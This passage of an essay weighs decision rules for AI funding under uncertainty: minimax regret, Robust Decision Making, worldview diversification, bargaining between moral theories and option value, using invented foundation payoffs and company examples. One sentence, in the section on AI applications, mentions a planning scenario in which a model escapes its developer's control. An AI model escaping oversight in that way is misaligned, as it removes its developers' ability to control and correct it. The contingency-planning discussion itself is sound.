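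They prove that maxmin keeps the status quo in problems of this kind, regardless of the data. Any plan that sometimes adopts the policy could adopt it where it does harm, whereas never adopting it can't leave the country worse off than it is now. The foundation's choice between A and B has no safe status quo, so maxmin could make some use of a forecaster there.

Minimax regret does respond to the data, but it may not give a single answer. When the data leave enough uncertainty, infinitely many rules achieve the lowest possible maximum regret, and they can recommend quite different policies on the same evidence. For some results, all of these rules split the population between policies or choose a policy at random. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest using the rule that does so least often, since many governments would struggle to apply a policy to a random part of the population. An organisation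 that says it is minimising its maximum regret may therefore still have to choose among these rules.

### An option that nobody would fund

A more basic objection is that regret depends on which other options were available. Suppose someone proposes a reckless Programme D, which would yield 80 units if the transformation is late but do 100 units of harm if it is early. B has a higher expected value than D at every credible probability, and minimax regret gives D no money. But D raises the best possible payoff in the late world from 60 units to 80, which increases the foundation's possible regret there. A's share therefore falls from 62.5% to 50%, and $12.5 million moves to B. A member of staff who prefers B could use this to get it more money, by proposing a project like D that nobody would fund.

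The RAND researcher Robert Lempert and his colleagues defend using regret to compare plans, arguing that decision makers want ones that "in retrospect, will not appear foolish" beside the alternatives. This is a real concern for a director who answers to a board. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss this defence but think it matters much more that a ranking shouldn't change when someone adds an irrelevant option.

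The foundation can avoid the problem with D by measuring regret in expected units across the credible range of probabilities, 0.2 to 0.6. D is never the best choice in that range, so A's share stays at 56%. An added option could still shift the split if it were best at one end of the range, but then it would be harder to call irrelevant.

### Regret at Alphabet and Meta

The heads of two of the largest spenders on AI have defended their plans by comparing the risk of investing too little with the risk of investing too much. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst asked whether the industry might have too much computing capacity by the following year. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us". He argued that Alphabet could use any spare infrastructure across its other businesses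 for a long time.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument a year later. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of investing too little was higher. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five, seven or more, and that he wanted Meta to be "prepared for the most optimistic cases". If it came later, Meta could use the extra computers to improve its recommendations and advertising, or sell access to other companies. In the very worst case, he said, Meta would have built a couple of years too early. It would take some loss and depreciation, then build more slowly until it needed the capacity it already had.

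Neither of them gave a figure for the cost of building too little, and the right amount to build depends on it. Suppose that building nothing would cost Meta $1 trillion if superintelligence came early, and that building as much as possible would waste $200 billion if it came late. If the first loss falls and the second rises in proportion to how much Meta builds, the minimax-regret choice is 1,000/1,200, or 83%, of the largest possible plan. If building nothing would cost only $200 billion, the choice is 50%. Judging that building too little is the worse mistake justifies leaning towards more spending, but it doesn't determine how much more.

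The comparison also leaves out probabilities, unless "risk" already includes them. With the same invented numbers, a company that maximises expected value should build as much as possible if the chance of early superintelligence is above one in six, and nothing extra if it is below. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten could agree with Zuckerberg about the size of the two mistakes and still oppose the spending.

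The company must also be able to survive the mistake it would rather risk. Meta earned $20.5 billion in operating profit in the third quarter of 2025 and held $44.4 billion in cash and securities. Losing $200 billion, about ten quarters of profit at that rate, would be very bad for Meta but probably not fatal. By contrast, Dario Amodei limited Anthropic's orders because a large enough error could have bankrupted it.

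The case for building early relies heavily on the other uses for spare computers. If Meta could recover half of the $200 billion through those uses, the minimax-regret choice would be 91% of the largest plan instead of 83%. But Meta would most need to sell spare capacity when demand for AI was disappointing, and its competitors might be trying to sell theirs at the same time. The analyst had asked Pichai about the whole industry, but he answered for Alphabet. If every company builds more for fear of falling behind, the industry is more likely to end up with too much capacity.

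Alphabet's results have supported Pichai so far. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year on strong demand for AI. Investors were less convinced by Meta, whose shares fell sharply after its October 2025 earnings call, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). High demand in 2026 suggests that the earlier data centres were worth building, but it is weaker evidence that the next ones will be, because they will open when many more are already running.

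### Robust Decision Making

Regret is easy to calculate with two programmes and two possible worlds. *Robust Decision Making*, which Lempert and others at RAND developed around 2000, is a method for problems with far more of both. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual practice of using models to describe a single best-estimate future. Analysts using the method test plans against many futures and look for the conditions in which each plan fails.

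Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example, a study by David Robalino and Lempert of whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon. It went roughly as follows:

1. Robalino and Lempert built a computer model in which many different households and firms choose how to use energy, and their choices affect the economy and later policy.
2. They chose three candidate plans: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
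3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain number. A search program then picked 1,611 combinations to stand for all the possible futures.
4. They found the five uncertainties that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and calculated each plan's regret in every future.
5. They identified the conditions under which each plan did well or badly. The combined plan could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and if, in addition, clean technology became cheaper with scale or people learned about it by using it.

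Finally, analysts search the full range of futures for cases where the recommendation fails. If they find any, they revise the plans and repeat the test.

The foundation could do a small version by hand, without agreeing on any probabilities. Suppose it wants at least 30 units whatever happens, but now doubts its payoff figures. A's full payoff could be from 60 to 120 units and B's from 40 to 80. An even split reaches the target in every early world, but fails in late worlds where B's full payoff is below 60. Giving A 25% and B 75% reaches the target in every late world, but misses it in nearly all the early ones. No split between A and B reaches the target in every world, so the foundation should look for a different kind of programme, such as C.

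That makes the method attractive when staff have argued about timelines for years. People who disagree about how likely a future is may still agree that a plan would fail in it. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that methods like this could repair the broken communication between experts, decision makers and the public.

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) show in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* how much the choice of decision rule can matter. They built 100 versions of the models that economists use to weigh the costs of climate policy, found the best policy under each version, then tested each policy under all 100 versions. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret reaches net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. A policy that treats all the versions as equally likely and maximises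 expected welfare takes nearly thirty years longer. The two differ because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst case.

Aversion to regret may not explain the whole thirty-year gap. Rennels and colleagues also picked the policy with the lowest *average* regret, and it too stops net emissions by 2050. But if every future counts equally, and regret and welfare are in the same units, the plan with the lowest average regret is the plan with the highest average welfare, so some of the gap must have another source. One possibility is that the equal-probability policy wasn't among the 100 candidates.

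### Good enough in most futures

Researchers who use Robust Decision Making often recommend *robust satisficing*, choosing the plan that is good enough across the widest range of futures or credible probabilities. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean looking at options one at a time and taking the first acceptable one, whereas robust satisficing compares options that have already been identified.

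Settling for good enough favours diversifying when the foundation's target is modest, but can favour a single bet when the target is ambitious. If the foundation wants an expected payoff of at least 35 units, it can give A any share from about 31% to 46% and reach the target at every credible probability of an early transformation. If it wants 40 units, no plan reaches the target throughout that range. Putting everything into A comes closest, because it succeeds whenever the probability is 0.4 or more, which is half the range.

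One of Mogensen and Thorstad's two challenges to robust satisficing is that it may rely on the probabilities it was supposed to do without. The foundation can say that A succeeds in "half the range" only if it treats equal steps in probability as equally important. On that measure, B succeeds over only a third of the range, because it reaches 40 units when the probability of an early transformation is a third or less. But if the foundation measured the range by the odds against an early transformation, which run from 4 down to 0.67, B would succeed over 60% of it and A over 25%. Choosing a measure looks much like deciding how probable each estimate is, which leaves robust satisficing open to the same objection as the smooth rule, that the foundation could simply average the estimates.

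Mogensen and Thorstad's possible answer is that weights on the estimates are probabilities only if exactly one estimate is correct. Some philosophers think that when evidence is thin, no precise probability is correct and we should hold the whole range. The weights would then measure how widely a plan succeeds across the estimates, not how likely each estimate is to be true. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will persuade. It also doesn't help someone who counts futures instead of probabilities, since exactly one future will happen. Even if the answer works, the foundation still has to choose between two measures that favour different programmes.

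The other challenge to settling for good enough is that a foundation could instead choose the plan that is best at the largest share of credible probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this rule is like an election in which each credible probability is a voter who names one favourite, so similar candidates can split the vote. A is the best programme over 56% of the foundation's range and beats B. Now suppose A comes in two versions, one that yields 100 units if early and nothing if late, and one that yields 99 if early and 1 if late. They are best over about 25% and 32% of the range, so the rule selects B, which is best over 43%, although B has not improved.

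Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which voters can support every candidate they find acceptable. With a target of 40 units, each version of A is acceptable over about half the range, and B still loses. This is a good reason to prefer robust satisficing to counting first places. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that this doesn't show robust satisficing beats every other rule, since some voting systems need no approval threshold.

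The argument also works only if "good enough" is a fixed amount. Users of Robust Decision Making usually define it as low regret, which brings back the problem of irrelevant options. The two definitions can lead to quite different advice. If the foundation wants at least 30 units in both worlds, it should give A between 30% and 50%. If it wants no more than 40 units of regret in either, it should give A between 60% and 67%. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer fixed thresholds for catastrophes in particular, because a disaster that no option could have prevented counts as zero regret, however bad it is.

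### Has anyone used it for AI?

Published work on AI has mostly borrowed the ideas but not the simulations. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and include too little planning for when prevention fails. He cites Robust Decision Making as a better approach and proposes a public registry of scenarios, such as a model that escapes its developer's control but can't improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would make them act and what they would do. The registry's staff could then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. This would test plans against many futures by having people compare documents rather than by running simulations.

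A 2025 report from RAND, where the method began, explores eight scenarios for how artificial general intelligence might affect world politics, according to RAND's newsletter *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). The carbon-tax study, by comparison, used 1,611 futures. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, a forum post that recommends the full method, says its author had not yet seen any computer modelling of this kind in the field.

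The first step, building the model, is harder for AI than for climate change. Climate economists disagree about how much damage warming will do, but they can start from well-tested physics of how carbon dioxide warms the planet. Nobody has an equally well-tested model of how AI progress leads to benefits or disasters. An AI organisation that ran thousands of simulations would be testing its plans only against futures its staff had thought to include.

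## Divide resources between worldviews

The rules so far assume that everyone at the foundation wants the same results and disagrees only about the probabilities. Donors also disagree about which results are worth having. *Worldview diversification* means dividing resources between several *worldviews*, sets of moral and empirical assumptions that each imply a ranking of projects. According to Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, four worldviews guide its grants:

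- **Global health and wellbeing** favours measurable improvements in people's lives, often for some of the world's poorest.
- **Global catastrophic risk** favours preventing unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit what humanity can achieve. AI safety fits most naturally here.
- **Scientific and technological progress** favours improvements in research and innovation that build on one another.
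- **The animal-inclusive worldview** extends moral concern to other animals.

### Three arguments for dividing the money

Coefficient Giving's main argument is that these worldviews may have no common scale. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former head of the organisation, gives figures that show how far apart two of them can be. At the time, a malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages could provide the equivalent of a year of a hen's life for about one cent. Someone who values the two kinds of year equally should think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, while someone who thinks hens can't suffer in a way that matters should think the campaigns do no good.

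If a donor who is torn between the two views averages them, the result depends on the unit. Suppose the donor thinks a hen-year is equally likely to be worth a hundredth or a millionth of a human year. Measured in human years, a hen-year is worth about 0.005 on average, and the campaigns come out 50 times better than the malaria charity. Measured in hen-years, a human year is worth either 100 or a million, about 500,000 on average, and the malaria charity comes out 50 times better. The donor's beliefs are the same in both calculations, so to choose between them, the donor would have to know which kind of year has the same value on both views.

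Coefficient Giving thinks some of these disagreements are about what kind of thing matters, and admits that this view is controversial. It therefore divides money largely by how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard.

Its other arguments would apply even if there were a common scale. One is diminishing returns within each worldview. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the money does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview, an even split does 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting everything into the best one does 10. But concentrating beats the even split once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others, so this argument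 gives little reason to diversify when the ratio might be 10,000.

The remaining argument for dividing resources is practical. A funder with staff in several fields can move money quickly if its views change, and can apply lessons from one field to another. Colleagues with different values are also more likely to notice each other's blind spots. Karnofsky added that a funder with ten long shots is more likely to have at least one success to learn from, though he conceded that many of the organisation's bets shared the same reasoning.

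Working in many areas has practical drawbacks too. Coefficient Giving's main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures later narrowed its giving because working in so many areas had "stretched us too thin". Each new cause took up its leaders' time, and it hadn't planned for this properly. It recognised that by narrowing its giving it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

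### Why a funder that can't go bankrupt still diversifies

Coefficient Giving, like some others, thinks funders can take bigger risks than investors because philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy. An investor who knew which share would do best would buy only that one. Similarly, a funder with perfect information might find that one worldview was far better than the others, and should then fund only that one. Coefficient Giving diversifies because it doubts that more information could settle which values are right and because it has enough money to run into diminishing returns, not to avoid the risk of achieving nothing.

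Smaller donors are less likely to run into diminishing returns. Karnofsky didn't think worldview diversification made sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. Coefficient Giving still says such donors can reasonably focus on one area. It directed over $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz in 2025, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Donors with a firm view can support a single fund.

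However, the advice to small donors does not fit well with the argument from values. Someone with $1,000 who is torn between helping people and helping animals lacks a common scale for the two, just as a billionaire does. The size of the gift affects how quickly returns diminish, but not whether the two kinds of good can be compared.

### What has changed since 2016

In 2016, Karnofsky put the expected-value argument first. He said the organisation aimed to be risk-neutral, and he tended to see the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark of expected value". He raised the lack of a common scale partly to question that calculation. Coefficient Giving now calls the argument from values the most compelling, and offers expected value as a reason to diversify even if a common scale exists.

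The current statement also leaves out an argument about fairness. Karnofsky imagined people with different values making an agreement before any of them knew who would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up far richer than the others should fund everyone's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. On his figures, the rich person would achieve half as much by their own values, while the others would gain a great deal. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to split the winnings.

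The organisation's list of worldviews has also changed. In the 2021 interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, published by 80,000 Hours, Cotra, then one of the organisation's researchers, described three main worldviews, which focused on the long-term future, people in the nearer term, and animals in the nearer term. Basic science was a smaller programme, which Cotra justified mainly by philanthropy's past successes in the field, but scientific progress is now a worldview in its own right.

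### How large should each share be?

Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for dividing resources between worldviews. The simplest proposal is that someone with *x*% credence in a moral theory should use *x*% of their resources as that theory recommends. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) calls this *Proportionality*. Suppose a foundation with $100 million has 40% credence in the catastrophic-risk worldview, 30% in global health, 20% in the animal-inclusive worldview and 10% in scientific progress. It would give them $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million respectively.

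The foundation choosing between Programmes A and B could apply the same rule by treating "early" and "late" as worldviews. With a 0.4 probability of an early transformation, A would get $40 million, as it does under the Kelly rule. The foundation could instead treat its two camps of staff as the worldviews. If it trusts them equally, the camp that puts the probability at 0.2 spends $50 million on B, and the camp that puts it at 0.6 spends $50 million on A. The average probability is still 0.4, but A gets $10 million more because the foundation has defined the worldviews differently.

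Proportional allocation also doesn't account for how much is at stake under each worldview. Cotra described an alternative that puts all the money behind the worldview with the most at stake, even if it has only 1% or 10% credence. Cotra favoured a mixture of methods, including "fairness agreements", under which a worldview loses money if its cause turns out to be less pressing than expected. For example, if the risk of human extinction proved tiny, the long-term worldview would lose part of its share. Cotra didn't want to rely heavily on these agreements, because it is hard to say what anyone should have expected before learning the facts.

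Dividing the money can also be self-defeating. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is torn between two moral theories, so she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme. The gifts cancel out, and buying bednets would have been better than this split under both theories. A funder torn between speeding up AI and slowing it down could waste its money in the same way, when funding better security at AI laboratories might have been better under both views. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore propose treating the theories as negotiators who can agree on a compromise.

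Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, model such negotiations with a version of the *Nash solution*. In its basic form, this picks the option that maximises the product of each side's gain over what it would get without a deal. If bargaining power is proportional to credence, each gain is raised to the power of that side's credence. Suppose one side cares only about the early payoff and the other only about the late one, and neither gets anything without a deal. The foundation then maximises

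(100*x*)⁰·⁴ × (60(1 − *x*))⁰·⁶.

The logarithm of this expression is the Kelly formula, so A's share is again 40%. In a case this simple, bargaining leads to the same split as Proportionality. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it an open question whether bargaining is better than using each theory's structure to put them all on a common scale and then maximising expected value.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose a *moral parliament* in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. Under majority rule, a bloc of 60 out of 100 delegates could ignore the other 40. Newberry and Ord prefer a system in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning, which gives both sides a reason to look for a compromise. Unlike proportionality, a parliament can also settle decisions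 that can't be split, such as whether to publish a dangerous research result.

### Trades that nobody makes

Coefficient Giving accepts doing less good by any one standard than it could by following that standard alone. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, shows a further loss. If a funder gives each worldview a fixed share every year, a different split could sometimes do more good by every standard at once.

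Suppose an extra $1 million would buy 10 units of health or 2 units of animal welfare this year, and 5 units of health or 3 units of animal welfare next year. If the funder moves $1 million from animals to health this year and does the reverse next year, it gains 5 units of health and 1 unit of animal welfare over the two years. The funder can see that this is better without comparing health with animal welfare, so the lack of a common scale doesn't justify leaving the budgets unchanged.

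The funder could fix this by allowing trades between the worldviews' budgets, or by letting the timing of each budget's spending vary. In the example, the funder would spend $1 million more on health this year and $1 million less next year, and do the opposite for animals. Sempere quotes a 2017 plan under which each of the organisation's pools of money would have its own standard for whether to make a grant or save the money. Sempere takes the plan as a sign of inconsistent values, but it would allow at least some of this flexibility. The objection is strongest against fixed annual budgets, though these make it easier for staff to plan.

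Sempere regards trading as a hack, because the terms would depend on which side negotiated better, and thinks a funder should instead estimate how much it values results in each area. Sempere thinks better estimates would cost less than $10 million, which is very little for a foundation with tens of billions. But Sempere admits that existing estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future.

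Going by its position, Coefficient Giving might reply that research can show how many hens a campaign helps, but may not show how much a hen matters. Sempere would respond that funders already make such comparisons when they choose grants. A funder that turns down 2 units of animal welfare for 10 units of health is acting as if a unit of health is worth at least 0.2 units of animal welfare. A defender can answer that the choice was a compromise between worldviews and doesn't have to reflect a single set of values. That seems a fair answer about the exchange rate between health and animal welfare, but it doesn't justify passing up a trade that would benefit every worldview.

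### Disagreements about values and about timelines

The argument from incommensurable values doesn't apply to AI timelines. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that in typical cases of factual uncertainty, such as betting at a casino, all the outcomes can be measured on one scale. The two-programme example assumes such a scale. If the staff learned that the transformation would come in 2029, they would all choose Programme A, but they still wouldn't know how much a hen matters.

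Dividing money by credence can sacrifice a lot of expected value when payoffs can be measured on a common scale. Like the Kelly rule, it would still give A only 40% of the money if A's full payoff were 1,000 units. At a probability of 0.4, the foundation would expect about 182 units, when it could have expected 400 by giving A everything.

Bargaining doesn't help much either. Suppose the camp that expects an early transformation borrows money from the other camp and promises to repay it after 2030 if the transformation hasn't happened. If it hasn't, both camps will agree that it is late, and since they want the same results, either camp would spend the money on the same things. The repayment therefore gives the lenders nothing extra.

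Defenders can reply that real worldviews don't separate neatly into values and facts. Karnofsky defined a worldview as a mixture of views about facts, morality and method that can be very hard to disentangle. People who disagree about timelines may also disagree about whether to trust extrapolated trends, and Karnofsky was unsure how much weight to give calculations based on poorly grounded numbers. This is a good reason to distrust a single figure such as 0.4, but not a good reason to conclude that the results can't be compared. Maxmin and minimax regret are designed for deep uncertainty of this kind about timelines.

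Coefficient Giving has treated timelines as a question for research. In 2016 Karnofsky thought it reasonable to expect a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which was part of the case for giving AI more attention. When the organisation was planning to expand its giving in 2018 and early 2019, Cotra began a detailed study of timelines, which seemed close to the most urgent factual question that could affect how it divided its budget. Its AI teams do hedge across timelines, but diminishing returns could justify that without appealing to incommensurable values.

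### An organisation that works only on AI

An organisation that works only on AI safety has in effect chosen one worldview. Coefficient Giving's position doesn't imply that such an organisation should add another, because a large funder can diversify by supporting several organisations that each specialise. The position also doesn't address how an AI organisation should choose between projects with the same aim. Tuna describes three strands of Coefficient Giving's AI safety work: finding out what advanced systems can do, developing technical and policy safeguards, and training people for the field. An organisation might fund all three because each has a limited number of good projects, even if its staff agree about values.

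However, some disagreements within AI organisations are about values. Staff may disagree about whether to prioritise people AI is harming now over future generations, or whether an AI system's interests could matter morally. Better forecasts wouldn't settle these questions, so an organisation could reasonably divide some of its budget in proportion to its credence in each view, or negotiate a compromise.

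The choice between Programmes A and B could also hide a dispute about values. Staff who give less weight to people not yet born could agree with their colleagues on the probability of an early transformation but still disagree about which programme to fund.

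## Keep options open until more is known

Under the rules so far, the foundation commits its whole $100 million today. It could instead hold some of the money and choose a programme once it knows more. *Option value* is the value of being able to decide later, with more information.

### Forests and factories

Economists first developed the idea for decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year examine irreversible choices, such as building on a wilderness.

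The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a government that can clear a forest for farmland or preserve it, but doesn't yet know whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest will be worth 320 if it does and only 60 if it doesn't. Keeping the forest for now and clearing it later is worth 140 in either case.

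Suppose the two cases are equally likely and clearing the forest today would be worth 200. Preserving it for good is worth 190 on average, so an analyst who compares these averages would clear it. But the government could also wait, find out what the forest contains, and clear it only if it turns out to be ordinary. Waiting is worth 140 if the forest is ordinary and 320 if it isn't, an average of 230. The option to wait is therefore worth 30, since the best the government could do by deciding today is 200. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, used the averages and ignored what they might learn.

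Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Suppose a factory costs $1.5 million to build and would earn $200,000 this year. From next year it will earn either $300,000 or $100,000 a year for ever, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now yields an average profit of $700,000 in today's money. Waiting a year, and building only if earnings turn out to be high, is worth about $818,000, because the owner gives up the first year's income but avoids the bad case. Building now gives up this option, which is worth about $118,000 more than the profit from building immediately. Dixit and Pindyck argue that an investor should count the lost option as part of the cost of investing.

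Fisher shows that the forest and factory calculations have the same mathematical form, though the OECD chapter cites later work that treats the two concepts as distinct but related. Neither calculation depends on risk aversion, so even a risk-neutral foundation can have good reason to wait.

### What has to be true

Keeping options open has value only if the commitment is hard to undo, useful information will arrive, and the organisation can still act afterwards.

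If the foundation could take its money back from Programme B at any time without loss, it could start B today and switch later. Most grants pay salaries, so the foundation can't recover the money once it is spent. But many commitments are only partly irreversible. A research group set up to study one kind of AI system can often switch to another, losing some months' work.

Information is useful only if it might change the decision. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty. This is a serious problem for delaying decisions about AI if Ord is right that timelines will stay uncertain.

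The last condition fails when delay itself causes harm. The OECD chapter discusses climate policy, where people often argue for waiting until the science improves. Waiting avoids irreversible spending, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and that may be irreversible too. Similarly, a foundation that delays funding a new AI research field keeps its money but can't later recover the years in which the field would have been growing.

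Even where all three conditions hold, option value may not be the most important consideration. The chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests which found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest. But uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about value, such as how much the rest of the world benefits from the trees. For a foundation, a better estimate of what each programme achieves could matter more than an elaborate calculation of when to commit.

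### What waiting is worth to the foundation

Suppose the foundation holds all $100 million until it knows whether the transformation is early or late, and then funds the right programme. By then it will have lost some of the benefit. Let *h* be the part of Programme A's value that it can still obtain in the early world, and *r* the part of Programme B's value that it can still obtain in the late one. Waiting yields 100*h* units if the transformation is early and 60*r* if it is late. With a 0.4 probability of early, the expected payoff is

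40*h* + 36*r*.

Backing A alone today is worth 40 units, so waiting is better when 40*h* + 36*r* exceeds 40.

| *h* | *r* | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Expected payoff at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 60 | 76 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 30 | 54 | 44.4 |
| 0.19 | 0.9 | 19 | 54 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 5 | 54 | 34.4 |

In the first row, the ideal case, the foundation learns the answer and loses nothing by waiting. Its payoff is 36 units higher than if it backed A, or nearly double. In the second row, waiting is still the best option even though the foundation loses 70% of A's value. In the last row, it loses nearly all of A's value, and waiting is worse than funding either programme today.

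The value of *h* depends on how much warning the foundation gets and how fast A can use the money. If clear signs appear two years before the transformation and A consists of grants to established laboratories, *h* might be fairly high. If A has to recruit and train people first, or if the first clear sign is the transformation itself, *h* could be close to zero. It is easier to keep *r* high, because B has longer to make up for a late start. However, B may need those early years to grow.

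The foundation can also compare its options without estimating a probability. Instead of waiting, it could give A a share *h* of the money today and B the rest. If the transformation is early, this split yields 100*h*, the same as waiting. If it is late, the split yields 60(1 − *h*), compared with 60*r* from waiting. Waiting is therefore better than this split only if *h* + *r* is greater than 1. When *h* is 0.05 and *r* is 0.9, the sum is 0.95, so the foundation would do better to put $5 million into A and $95 million into B today. It would get the same 5 units in the early world and 57 instead of 54 in the late one. Staff who disagree about timelines could all accept this result if they agree on *h* and *r*.

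When *h* is 0.3, the sum is 1.2, and waiting is better than funding A alone or B alone if the probability of early is between about 0.17 and 0.44. Above that range, the foundation should fund A at once. Its credible estimates of the probability run from 0.2 to 0.6, so the dispute over probabilities still affects whether it should wait or fund A.

### Reserves, stages, flexible staff and trials

People who recommend keeping options open often mean holding money in reserve, but there are other ways to do it. An organisation can spend a reserve on anything, including a programme nobody has thought of yet. But the money doesn't pay for hiring or training while it is held, so it doesn't raise *h*.

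A *staged commitment* pays for the first part of a programme and postpones the decision about the rest. Suppose the foundation starts in the worst position in the table, with *h* at 0.05. It spends $10 million now on a small team that could expand Programme A quickly, which raises *h* to 0.5 for the remaining $90 million. Even if the team achieves nothing else, the expected payoff at 0.4 is 47.2 units, compared with 34.4 from holding the money and 40 from funding A in full. These figures are invented, but the first stage would still beat funding A in full if it raised *h* to just over 0.3.

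Companies buy such options too. Anthropic can cancel most of its computing deal with Elon Musk's companies at 90 days' notice, which lets it use the capacity now without committing to pay for years of it. A funder needs a similar right to stop. Ending support for a team is unpleasant once it has staff and a public reputation, so the second stage can become automatic. The foundation can reduce this risk by writing down, before the first payment, what would make it stop.

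Some skills and staff are useful in several futures. An official who has learned to investigate AI accidents could respond to a crisis in 2029 or help write a treaty in 2040. Organisations can invest in such people without waiting for better forecasts and move them between tasks when the situation changes. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six possible American strategies and recommend starting with "no-regret steps". Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a national AI strategy.

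Few of these steps are free of regret in the technical sense, though. Programme C, the training scheme, yields 38 units whenever the transformation comes. Choosing it would leave the foundation with 62 units of regret if the transformation came early, because Programme A would have yielded 100. Such a programme is attractive because it is always of some use, but the foundation still has to ask how much it gives up for that.

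With a *trial investment*, the organisation learns by acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's original argument was about information that arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If the organisation can get the information only by trying something, it learns nothing by waiting, and uncertainty becomes a reason to start on a small scale.

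Suppose A's full payoff is equally likely to be 160 or 40 units, so it still averages 100, and a quick $5 million trial would show which. The foundation then puts the remaining $95 million into A if the payoff is 160, or into B if it is 40. At a probability of 0.4, the expected payoff is 47.5 units with the trial, compared with 40 from backing A without it. But the trial can only show how well A works. No grant to A will show when AI will transform the world, so a foundation whose main doubt is about timelines can't settle it this way.

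### Spreading first and concentrating later

Manski combines trials with diversification. Suppose people in the x-pox example fall ill in two waves. If the health agency gives each of the two treatments to half of the first wave, half of that wave survives. The agency then knows which treatment works and can save everyone in the second wave. Diversifying at first limits the damage from choosing the wrong treatment and provides the evidence for concentrating later.

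Manski calls this *adaptive diversification*. Each year, the planner applies the minimax-regret rule to what is known by then. In the school example, pupils average 2.7 years of high school without the summer programme. The district sees each year how many of the first participants pass another grade, which narrows the range of averages that the programme might produce.

| Years since the programme began | Possible average with the programme | Share of new pupils who get it |
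|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 years | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 years | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 years | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 years | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 years | 100% |

The programme turns out to be better than the usual curriculum, but because the district introduces it gradually, the first group of pupils averages 2.83 years instead of a possible 3.1. If the programme had been harmful, a gradual introduction would have protected most of them.

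The usual practice is to test a new treatment on a small group and then adopt it for everyone or for no one, depending on a statistical test. American drug trials typically give the new drug to two or three thousand people, even when millions might need it. Under Manski's method, the share of people who get the new treatment can be large from the start and changes gradually with the evidence. The planner chooses each group's allocation for that group's benefit, so early participants aren't made worse off for the sake of later ones. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) makes an exception for options with large fixed costs, where a partial allocation may not be worthwhile.

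A foundation could use the method to choose between two training courses for AI safety researchers. It would fund both, follow the graduates, and move money towards the course whose graduates did better. But the school district needed four years to get a definite answer. A foundation that began in December 2026 and needed as long would have its answer in December 2030, at the end of the early period. It could judge the courses sooner by something easier to measure, such as how many graduates find jobs in the field, but Manski warns against relying on such substitutes, because a treatment can improve the substitute without improving the outcome people care about.

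### RAND's plans for the United States

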